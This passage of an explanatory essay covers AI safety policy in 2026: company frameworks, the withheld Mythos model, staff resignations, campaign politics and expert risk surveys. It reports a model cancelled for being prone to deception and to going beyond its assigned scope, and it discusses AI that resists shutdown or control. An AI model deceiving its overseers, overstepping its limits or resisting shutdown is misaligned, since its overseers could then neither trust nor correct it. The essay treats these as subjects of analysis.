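Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public but non-binding safety goals, grades its own progress, and publishes a risk report every three to six months. In April, it revised the policy to clarify that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

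In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable. He still preferred an open retreat to a silent change just before a release. The people most likely to have been misled are those who believed the commitments were binding. Some outsiders say Anthropic employees told them they were, and anyone who joined the company for that reason relied on commitments that lasted less than two and a half years.

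The rewrite came less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect, which fits the prediction that such laws make frameworks vaguer. But Anthropic didn't cite the law as a reason, and it says a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, addresses the legal requirements.

### OpenAI's conditional promise

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

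Such a clause could lower standards. Suppose four companies' filters each stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a fifth company releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 50%. Attackers will use the fifth model. Any of the other four could then relax its filters to 60% and truthfully say that it had barely raised the risk and still had better safeguards than its rival. But if the fifth company later repairs its filters, attackers can switch to a model whose filters were relaxed. The clause would be safer if the exception ended as soon as the rival fixed or withdrew its model.

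*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI also hadn't worked out how to respond to a model at "Critical", its highest danger level. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity. It released the model within about two weeks. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face attack, and its new monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). So OpenAI committed substantial computing power to extra safeguards, but it was still settling its rules when it had a valuable model nearly ready to sell, which is a bad time to decide how much safety is enough.

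### Binding one company while rivals continue

An Anthropic executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. A company that falls behind may also lose its influence over its competitors. The argument for a binding promise is that a company judges its own models least reliably when it has the most to lose by waiting.

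Companies have sometimes cancelled releases or delayed training anyway. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research that makes later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

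Anthropic thus slowed down after giving up its promise to do so, but outsiders can't easily check what such a delay achieves. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the delay was safety-washing, since Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. Another reader replied that an insider would probably expose a fake delay. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic could settle this by comparing the delay with the company's earlier training schedule.

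OpenAI's restraint also hurt it commercially, because some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but thought no private company should be making it, since its competitors have strong reasons to release whatever they have.

### Keeping Mythos from the public

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but decided not to offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to about a dozen organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to around 40 others that build or maintain important software. The company wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers got equally capable models.

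The head start lasts about four months, until open-weight models catch up, so most attackers never get to use the flaws that defenders fix in that time. Everyone who installs the fixes benefits, including people without access to Mythos. But each published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that takes a year to update its software could be more exposed than before.

One objection is that Anthropic, a private company, chose who could defend themselves first, and mostly chose large organisations. A small company whose software isn't on anyone's list gets no help. Some critics also suspected that calling the model "too dangerous to release" was partly advertising. This second objection weakens the first, because early access matters much less if Anthropic exaggerated what the model could do.

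A developer may still use a model it withholds from the public to help build the next one. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Withholding a model therefore reduces misuse by outsiders but does little about accidents inside the company, and it makes those accidents harder for outsiders to foresee. Letting independent evaluators examine withheld models would fix much of this without giving attackers access.

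### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Training on human feedback began partly as safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had people watch pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and choose the better clip in each pair. A model learned to predict their choices, and the robot learned to do whatever that model scored highly. It learned a backflip this way, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. The researchers hoped the method would eventually convey more complicated human aims to AI systems.

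In 2022, OpenAI used the method on language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained with feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method, and its success brought a lot of money and competition into the field. Some critics conclude that safety researchers helped start the race they now want to slow down.

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research, has argued that companies would soon have adopted something similar without it, because the method is fairly simple and the commercial reward is large. He also sees the method as a foundation for better safety methods. If the research brought dangerous AI forward by six months, it still left people safer if it advanced safety work by more than that. Nobody has measured either figure. People now raise the same worry about tests of dangerous abilities and about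 interpretability, the study of how models work inside, because both can help developers improve their models.

### Companies founded because of safety fears

Worries about AI also helped create the companies racing to build it. DeepMind's founders met an early investor through a conference organised by people who thought advanced AI might be dangerous. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned of the danger, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic, partly to put more weight on safety. Daniel Filan, a researcher quoted by Transformer, compares this to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

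Defenders reply that somebody would have built these systems anyway, and that safety-minded founders at least changed how the industry behaves. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. Amodei says such practices spread partly through new recruits, whom Anthropic asks to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

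Another reader of StanislavKrym's post offered some numbers for why a careful company might stay in the race. Suppose things go badly 20% of the time if the careful company builds superintelligence and 40% of the time if a rival does. If the careful company has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall risk is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 20\% + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 40\% \approx 33\%.$$

If it drops out, the risk is 40%, so taking part seems to remove almost seven percentage points. But this assumes that the race would be equally dangerous without the company. If one more strong competitor makes everybody hurry and raises the risk by more than seven points, the company does more harm than good. If it persuades its rivals to be more careful, it does more good than calculated. People who disagree about Anthropic mostly disagree about these two effects.

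### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged others to follow, arguing that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough. Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, described dismissing the danger for years in order to keep doing enjoyable work, and asked employees to consider whether they were doing the same. They could instead work for organisations such as LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just promised it more than \$200 million.

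Bengio accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. Benton, who left Anthropic to join the independent evaluator METR, says many former colleagues feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them and their companies if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

When one researcher leaves, the effect depends on who replaces them. If the company hires someone equally skilled who worries less about safety, the technical work continues but the company loses a voice for caution. If many people leave together, the company can't replace them so easily, and Bengio was writing to all of them. But a mass departure would leave fewer people inside who could recognise a danger and report it, and perhaps nobody who qualified for California's new whistleblower protections.

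*Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest in the days after Coxon's resignation, though the company heads' calls for a slowdown added to it. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff who remained at Anthropic also publicly endorsed the warning. People can therefore stay and still speak out, and a warning from someone who still has a job to lose may carry particular weight. A tenth resignation would probably get much less attention than the first. It seems reasonable for people to stay if they can point to decisions they have changed, and to leave if they can't.

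### Does public pressure provoke a backlash?

Campaigners face a similar choice between quiet influence and open pressure. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Flood* that money from AI safety supporters will provoke opponents to spend in response if it flows through a few similar organisations, because a small, recognisable group is easy to attack.

Leicht's main example is the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Public First, a network that supports AI safeguards, backed Alex Bores, the sponsor of the state's frontier AI law, and the industry-funded Leading the Future spent heavily against him. Bores lost despite \$19 million in support. The winner, Micah Lasher, had been the favourite from the start, so the result is weak evidence of whether either side's money changed votes. Leicht is more worried about politicians elsewhere. Congressional leaders have encouraged members not to take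 a position on AI, and some candidates now avoid the subject.

Safety campaigns can also punish legislators who compromise. After Representative Lori Trahan helped draft the bill that would have overridden state AI laws in exchange for federal safety rules, a leading safety group ran advertisements against her. Leicht says the advertisements left out the bill's safety provisions and linked it to school shootings. Other legislators might decide that such a deal isn't worth the trouble. Leicht wants a wider range of safety groups, so that politicians of both parties can find one they agree with.

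The case for involving the public starts with the quiet approach's failure to produce strong rules. Gabriel Alfour, who advises the campaign group ControlAI, argues that many voters and legislators have never heard the risk of extinction explained plainly, so campaigners should try explaining it before assuming that people are hard to persuade. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, argued in 2022 that convincing people of the danger is easier than many researchers think. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will pass AI legislation anyway, and that organised groups of voters will shape it.

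Polls suggest the public is receptive to a popular movement on AI, though not mainly because it fears extinction. Transformer reported that in a 2026 NBC News poll, voters had a worse net opinion of AI than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. This supports another of Leicht's objections, that a popular movement would campaign about jobs, children and data centres and drop the largest risks. Supporters of such a movement think a broad coalition is the only way to get those risks onto the agenda.

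There is little sign yet that voters have split along party lines. In June's Verasight poll, 89% supported independent review, which would be impossible if most of one party's voters opposed it. Members of both parties have also sponsored AI bills together. Politicians could still polarise the issue before voters do, especially as the industry-funded group Leading the Future has reported raising more than \$75 million and claims a total of \$140 million. Asking Republicans and Democrats the same question every few months, in districts with and without heavy campaign spending on AI, would show whether the campaigns polarise voters.

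Frightening messages might also inspire violence. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people a better outlet, and notes that decades of climate campaigning didn't produce comparable attacks on oil executives. One case can't show whether campaigning inspires more violence than it prevents, but campaigners can reduce the danger by giving people something lawful and useful to do.

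### Do weak laws lead to stronger ones?

Campaigners who can't get a strict law have to decide whether to support a mild one. A mild law could get politicians used to regulating AI, or it could let them say they have already dealt with the problem. MichaelDickens calls the second possibility "regulation fatigue" and found some cases where strong rules followed weak ones and others where no further rules followed. Even where a strong law came later, the weak one may not have caused it, because growing public concern could have produced both.

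The 1983 review that MichaelDickens cites, by Beaman and colleagues, combined 15 years of experiments on this "foot-in-the-door" effect and found mixed results. In a well-known example, a stranger first asks people to sign a petition and later asks them to put up a large sign in their garden. In some experiments, the small request made people less willing to accept the large one. Legislators also differ from householders because they answer to voters and lobbyists, and many of those voting on the second law may not have been in office for the first.

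The state AI laws fit the more hopeful view, since Illinois's law came after California's and is stricter. But New York weakened its law before it took effect, and the accidents of summer 2026 gave states a reason to act regardless of what they had already passed.

MichaelDickens supports mild laws such as California's and New York's partly because they weren't competing with stronger bills, but would rather campaigners spent most of their limited time on stronger measures. That reason for support wouldn't apply to a mild federal law that overrode state laws, because it could block stronger ones. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

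Researchers could learn more by comparing states that narrowly passed a mild AI law with states that narrowly rejected one, since legislators in the two groups probably had similar views beforehand. If the first group passes strict laws more often over the next few years, the mild laws probably helped, and if it passes them less often, the mild laws probably reduced support for further regulation.

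## Where do experts agree, and why do they split on the rest?

AI policy is too new to show whether mild laws lead to stricter ones, or which policies backfire, so much of the available evidence is expert judgement. Several teams have surveyed experts since 2024, and most of those experts favour reporting accidents and letting outsiders examine models. They disagree greatly about how large the dangers are, and the surveys barely cover the policies people argue about most.

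### Agreement on reporting and audits

In the 2024 survey that bears most directly on policy, 76 experts judged 27 ways of reducing four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of them agreed that reporting safety incidents would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before a model's release would be.

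Only six of these experts (about 8%) worked in industry, while academia and non-profits each supplied about 40%. Companies would bear most of the cost of an audit, so a survey with more of their staff might have found less support. The experts also judged how well each measure would work against a particular risk, not whether it could backfire. An audit might catch many dangerous models and still create false confidence in the ones that pass. The four risks didn't include misalignment, and they covered power concentration only through its effect on democracy.

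For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) consulted 29 European policymakers, academics and other specialists in mid-2024. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds without knowing who else is taking part. The experts agreed that whether AI regulation stays useful depends more on how officials implement and enforce it than on its scope or technical details. They also thought some of the policies they most wanted, such as a larger role for citizens, were unlikely to happen.

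Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 people, but only 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, with no more than two from industry in either. In the first round, 55% (about 12 people) named the concentration of power as a particular threat to democratic societies.

A much larger Delphi study followed in late 2025, with 272 experts from many countries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel considered governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models most responsible for dealing with AI's risks, and users and the public most exposed to them. This fits the game in which a weak rule backfires because it puts the whole duty on downstream companies. MIT's summary for general readers, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that voluntary action by developers isn't enough and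 that AI needs rules backed by enforcement. The researchers drew that conclusion themselves, since the panel rated risks and responsibilities but did not vote on laws.

### Forecasts of disaster

The same panel gave 18 of the 24 kinds of risk it considered at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The panel still put five risks, including the centralisation of power, above 10% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions.

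A catastrophe was defined broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than \$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-wide damage to something like democratic norms. Most people would consider a million deaths far worse than a \$100 billion loss. The categories also overlap, so the percentages can't simply be added together. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

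Another group of experts gave forecasts between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the ninth round of the LEAP panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares their answers with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does \$100 billion of damage. If such an event happens, the experts thought there was a 50% chance it would come by 2035. Multiplying these figures gives about a 31% chance by 2035.

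That is hard to reconcile with the larger panel, which gave a single kind of risk a 21.5% chance over a period about half as long, with a far higher threshold for deaths. The difference may partly come from how the researchers combined the answers. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the LEAP figures are medians.

The LEAP experts also considered a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks.

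| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert also gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. On these forecasts, faster AI progress makes both mass death and the loss of democracy more likely. That lends some support to slowing down, but the experts weren't considering a slowdown enforced by a government with sweeping new powers, which might reduce the risk of mass death while increasing the risk to democracy.

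The panel gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order against Anthropic, which came two days after the survey closed, didn't count because the company had already released the models. The panel was forecasting what governments will do, so an expert who thinks such restrictions would be disastrous could still expect them.

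In a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, 350 foreign policy experts made predictions about the world in 2035 (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). More than 80% expected fragmented governance of AI, and only 5% expected courts and regulators to keep up with the technology. They were split on who will be able to build frontier AI, with 46% expecting a few actors and 54% expecting dozens of states and other groups. The first group probably assumes that frontier models will stay expensive, and the second that they will become cheap. Licensing and chip controls depend heavily on the first group being right. The respondents probably know more about how governments behave than about where AI is heading, so their pessimism about regulators deserves more weight than their guesses about the cost of models.

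Older surveys are mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts surveyed thousands of machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would exceed human performance was 2061. Roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. The 2061 date looks much too late after the progress of 2026, but the survey shows that concern was common among researchers before the recent accidents.

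### Policies the surveys leave out

None of these surveys asked experts whether a pause, compulsory licensing, chip export controls, limits on open weights or emergency powers would make people more or less safe. The closest question, in a survey by Severin Field, was when the world should build AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Most safety researchers answered "eventually, but not soon", while answers from people in industry varied more. But someone can want the technology to come later without supporting a particular law to delay it. On pandemics, the biosecurity experts who forecast the effect of DNA screening and private model weights didn't estimate how many people might die if the rules slowed vaccine research.

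Researchers could fairly easily do better by describing a specific policy and what would happen without it, then asking each expert how likely the policy is to raise the risk it targets, how likely it is to raise a different risk, and by how much. They would also ask the same experts how likely they think each disaster is. Researchers could then tell which experts disagree about the policy's effects and which disagree about how likely the disasters are.

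### How likely, and how soon

Experts' views of the danger from AI are hard to shift. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters had four months and incentives to share their best arguments about threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much.

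The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller follow-up designed to find out why. In the spring of 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked together for eight weeks. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

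The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

Good cruxes are rare because a question can be expected to narrow the gap between two sides only if they expect different answers to it. Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think a certain question is equally likely to turn out yes or no. A yes would move the worried expert to 26% and the sceptic to 1.8%, while a no would move them to 14% and 0.2%. The gap would be 24.2 points after a yes and 13.8 after a no, which averages to 19 points, the same as today. The average stays the same because a consistent forecaster's possible future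 estimates always average out to the present one.

Much of the participants' disagreement was about what would happen well after 2030. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger. Their estimates of the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

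The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones. The worried participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments.

The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how far apart experts are in general. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, helped find the worried participants. The failure to converge isn't unusual, however. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had collaborated with their intellectual opponents reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, and 41% said the answer was complicated.

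The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. The accidents of 2026 come closer to such demonstrations than anything available in 2023, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

### Tool or agent

Experts disagree about whether advanced AI will be a tool or will have goals of its own. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI or studied it, and 111 replied. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a system that misbehaved. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

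Experts who agree about a policy's side effects can still disagree about whether it backfires, because they disagree about whether AI will stay under human control. If AI will always be a tool that people can switch off, a pause prevents little harm from misalignment, and even a modest increase in some other danger would make it backfire. The same pause could be worth considerable side effects if AI is likely to resist control. People who see AI as a tool can still worry a lot about misuse, since a terrorist or a dictator could do harm with AI that stays fully under their control.

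Field found that the least concerned people were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that better explanations would help. They might, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so familiarity may be a result of concern as much as a cause. The sceptics in the 2023 study also stayed sceptical after learning the arguments well.

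Only one in ten people replied. No more than about ten of them were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme, so that group's average answers are rough. Also, 42% of respondents agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to worry about, and some of them have probably changed their minds since. Still, the two camps had something in common. About 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

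### Which danger is bigger

One of the sceptics in the 2023 study argued that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That argument is reasonable for a policy with no serious side effects, but it fails when a policy reduces one danger and increases another.

In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, Rob Wiblin observed that people worried about misalignment usually want fewer AI projects and more control over compute, while people worried about a power grab want AI spread as widely as possible. Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, agreed that measures against one danger can make the other worse.

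Suppose everyone agrees that a policy would halve the risk of misalignment and double the risk of tyranny. The table shows how three people who start with different views of those risks would judge the policy's effect.

| | Misalignment, without → with policy | Tyranny, without → with policy | Total, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly fears misalignment | 20% → 10% | 2% → 4% | 22% → 14% |
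| Fears both | 10% → 5% | 5% → 10% | 15% → 15% |
| Mostly fears tyranny | 1% → 0.5% | 5% → 10% | 6% → 10.5% |

If $m$ is the original risk of misalignment and $t$ the original risk of tyranny, the policy changes the total by

$$t - \frac{m}{2}.$$

The policy therefore backfires in the view of anyone who thinks tyranny is more than half as likely as misalignment, assuming the two would be equally bad. Better research on the policy wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about what it does.

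Someone who mostly fears misalignment would be better off with the policy even if it made tyranny almost six times as likely, while someone who mostly fears tyranny would accept it only if it raised that risk by less than a tenth. Both would support a version of it in which courts, time limits and outside inspectors kept the increase that small. This may help explain why incident reporting is so popular. It tells officials about accidents but gives them little new power, so people can support it whichever danger they fear most. Licensing, limits on open weights and a single national AI project, by contrast, all give somebody much more control.

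The 272-expert panel's estimates are close to the break-even line. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, and from the centralisation of power at more than 10%. Both categories are broader than those in the example, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many experts with middling views would see the benefits and harms of such a policy as nearly equal.

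### Trust and self-interest

Two people with the same fears can still disagree because they trust different institutions. The essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* gives the hypothetical example of an official safety agency blocking a new model because it is slightly worse than the last one at recognising people with facial tattoos or partially shaved heads. It argues that regulation will almost certainly target the wrong things and reduce companies' work on the safety problems that matter. By contrast, the foreign policy experts listed regulatory capture among their main concerns because they feared AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

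People who distrust companies or officials can still support regulation. Those who distrust companies but trust officials will probably like licensing, while those who distrust officials will prefer liability or published test results, which leave less to officials' discretion. Those who distrust both have the hardest choice and may end up favouring simple rules that outsiders can check.

Money and careers could also influence experts' opinions. Karnofsky is married to one of Anthropic's founders and has a large financial stake in the company. In the interview, he argues that a safety-minded company does more good by staying in the race than by dropping out, a conclusion that also suits Anthropic. The argument may still be right. Safety researchers have interests too, since their funding depends on people believing that AI is dangerous.

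Self-interest can't explain the whole split. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 study were generalist forecasters, not AI professionals, and after eight weeks their median estimate was still more than 160 times lower than the worried group's. People also choose jobs that fit their beliefs. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is more likely to become a safety researcher, so the professions would disagree even if no job changed anyone's mind. Surveying the same people before and after they joined or left an AI company would show how much the job itself changes their views.

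### Are the odds of helping barely better than even?

Some experts doubt that anyone can tell whether work on AI safety does good. Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether a well-defined project could be 60% likely to help, or closer to 51%. Karnofsky thought the odds were "worse than 51/49". Alignment research, for instance, might draw people away from a better approach or convince them that the problem is solved. A method for controlling AI could help a small group seize power. Someone doing excellent work might do net harm by annoying the wrong person.

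*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* opens by saying that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse, which makes his view sound more drastic than it was. He was referring to the effect of AI safety work over the next several billion years, and he accepted that 60 to 40 was more reasonable for narrower aims. Whether a law backfires usually concerns the next few decades, so the second figure is more relevant. The essay is more convincing about what it calls hidden failure. A safety project can win funding, users and citations and still achieve nothing, because the people running it have no market or measurement that would show them they have failed.

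A policy with a 60% chance of working can still do more harm than good on average if failure would do enough harm. For example, if it removes 10 units of harm when it works and adds 16 when it backfires, it adds an average of 0.4 units of harm. An estimate of how bad failure would be can therefore matter more than a few extra percentage points of confidence that the policy will work.

Near-even odds are also no reason to prefer doing nothing. Blocking a law or leaving the decision to companies has unpredictable long-run effects too. If all the options are equally hard to predict over billions of years, it makes sense to compare them over the period we can say something about.

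Uncertainty does more damage when any one of several people can act alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If five laboratories each discover something that would be harmful to publish, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing it would help, there is a 41% chance that at least one will publish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize most. A sensible bidder bids less to allow for this, and a sensible laboratory would likewise want stronger evidence before acting alone. The same problem affects decisions to publish model weights or dangerous biology, and emergency orders that one official can issue. Laws need a majority, so one person's mistake is not enough to pass a bad one, though most legislators may share the same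 mistake.

### Too little regulation or too much?

Some people who worry about AI accept that rules can go wrong but consider weak regulation much more dangerous. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of extinction from AI, took this position in reply to Nick Bostrom. Bostrom thought society wasn't yet worried enough about AI but had begun to fear that it would overreact. Bensinger, quoted in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, agreed that overshooting was a real risk but thought it "far smaller than the risk of undershooting". He also cared about the benefits of AI, and had written that the institute's leaders would consider it the worst catastrophe in history if human-level AI were never built.

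The best reason for Bensinger's view is that a country can usually loosen a rule that proves too strict, while nobody can reverse extinction. That makes the view strong if badly designed rules mostly waste money, but much weaker if they often create new dangers. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a strict rule and 5% if the rule works. If a badly designed version would raise the risk to 12%, adopting the rule lowers the risk on average as long as it has at least a 29% chance of working. If a bad version would raise the risk to 20%, the rule needs more than a two-in-three chance of working.

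Describing regulation as "too much" or "too little" also leaves out differences in what the rules cover. A government can ask too much of small companies that sell hiring software while ignoring dangerous experiments inside the largest developers, so critics of overregulation and critics of underregulation could both be right about the same country.

They also disagree about what governments will do if nobody campaigns for new rules. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects society to respond strongly to AI by default, which weakens the case for pushing for heavy regulation early. But only one in twenty of the foreign policy experts thought domestic institutions would keep pace. Events in 2026 partly supported both views. Congress still hadn't passed a general AI law by December, but officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

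More than 70% of the foreign policy experts thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, too little regulation now could lead to too much later, because frightened governments would write rules in a hurry. That would give people who mainly fear heavy-handed regulation a reason to support modest, carefully written rules before an accident.
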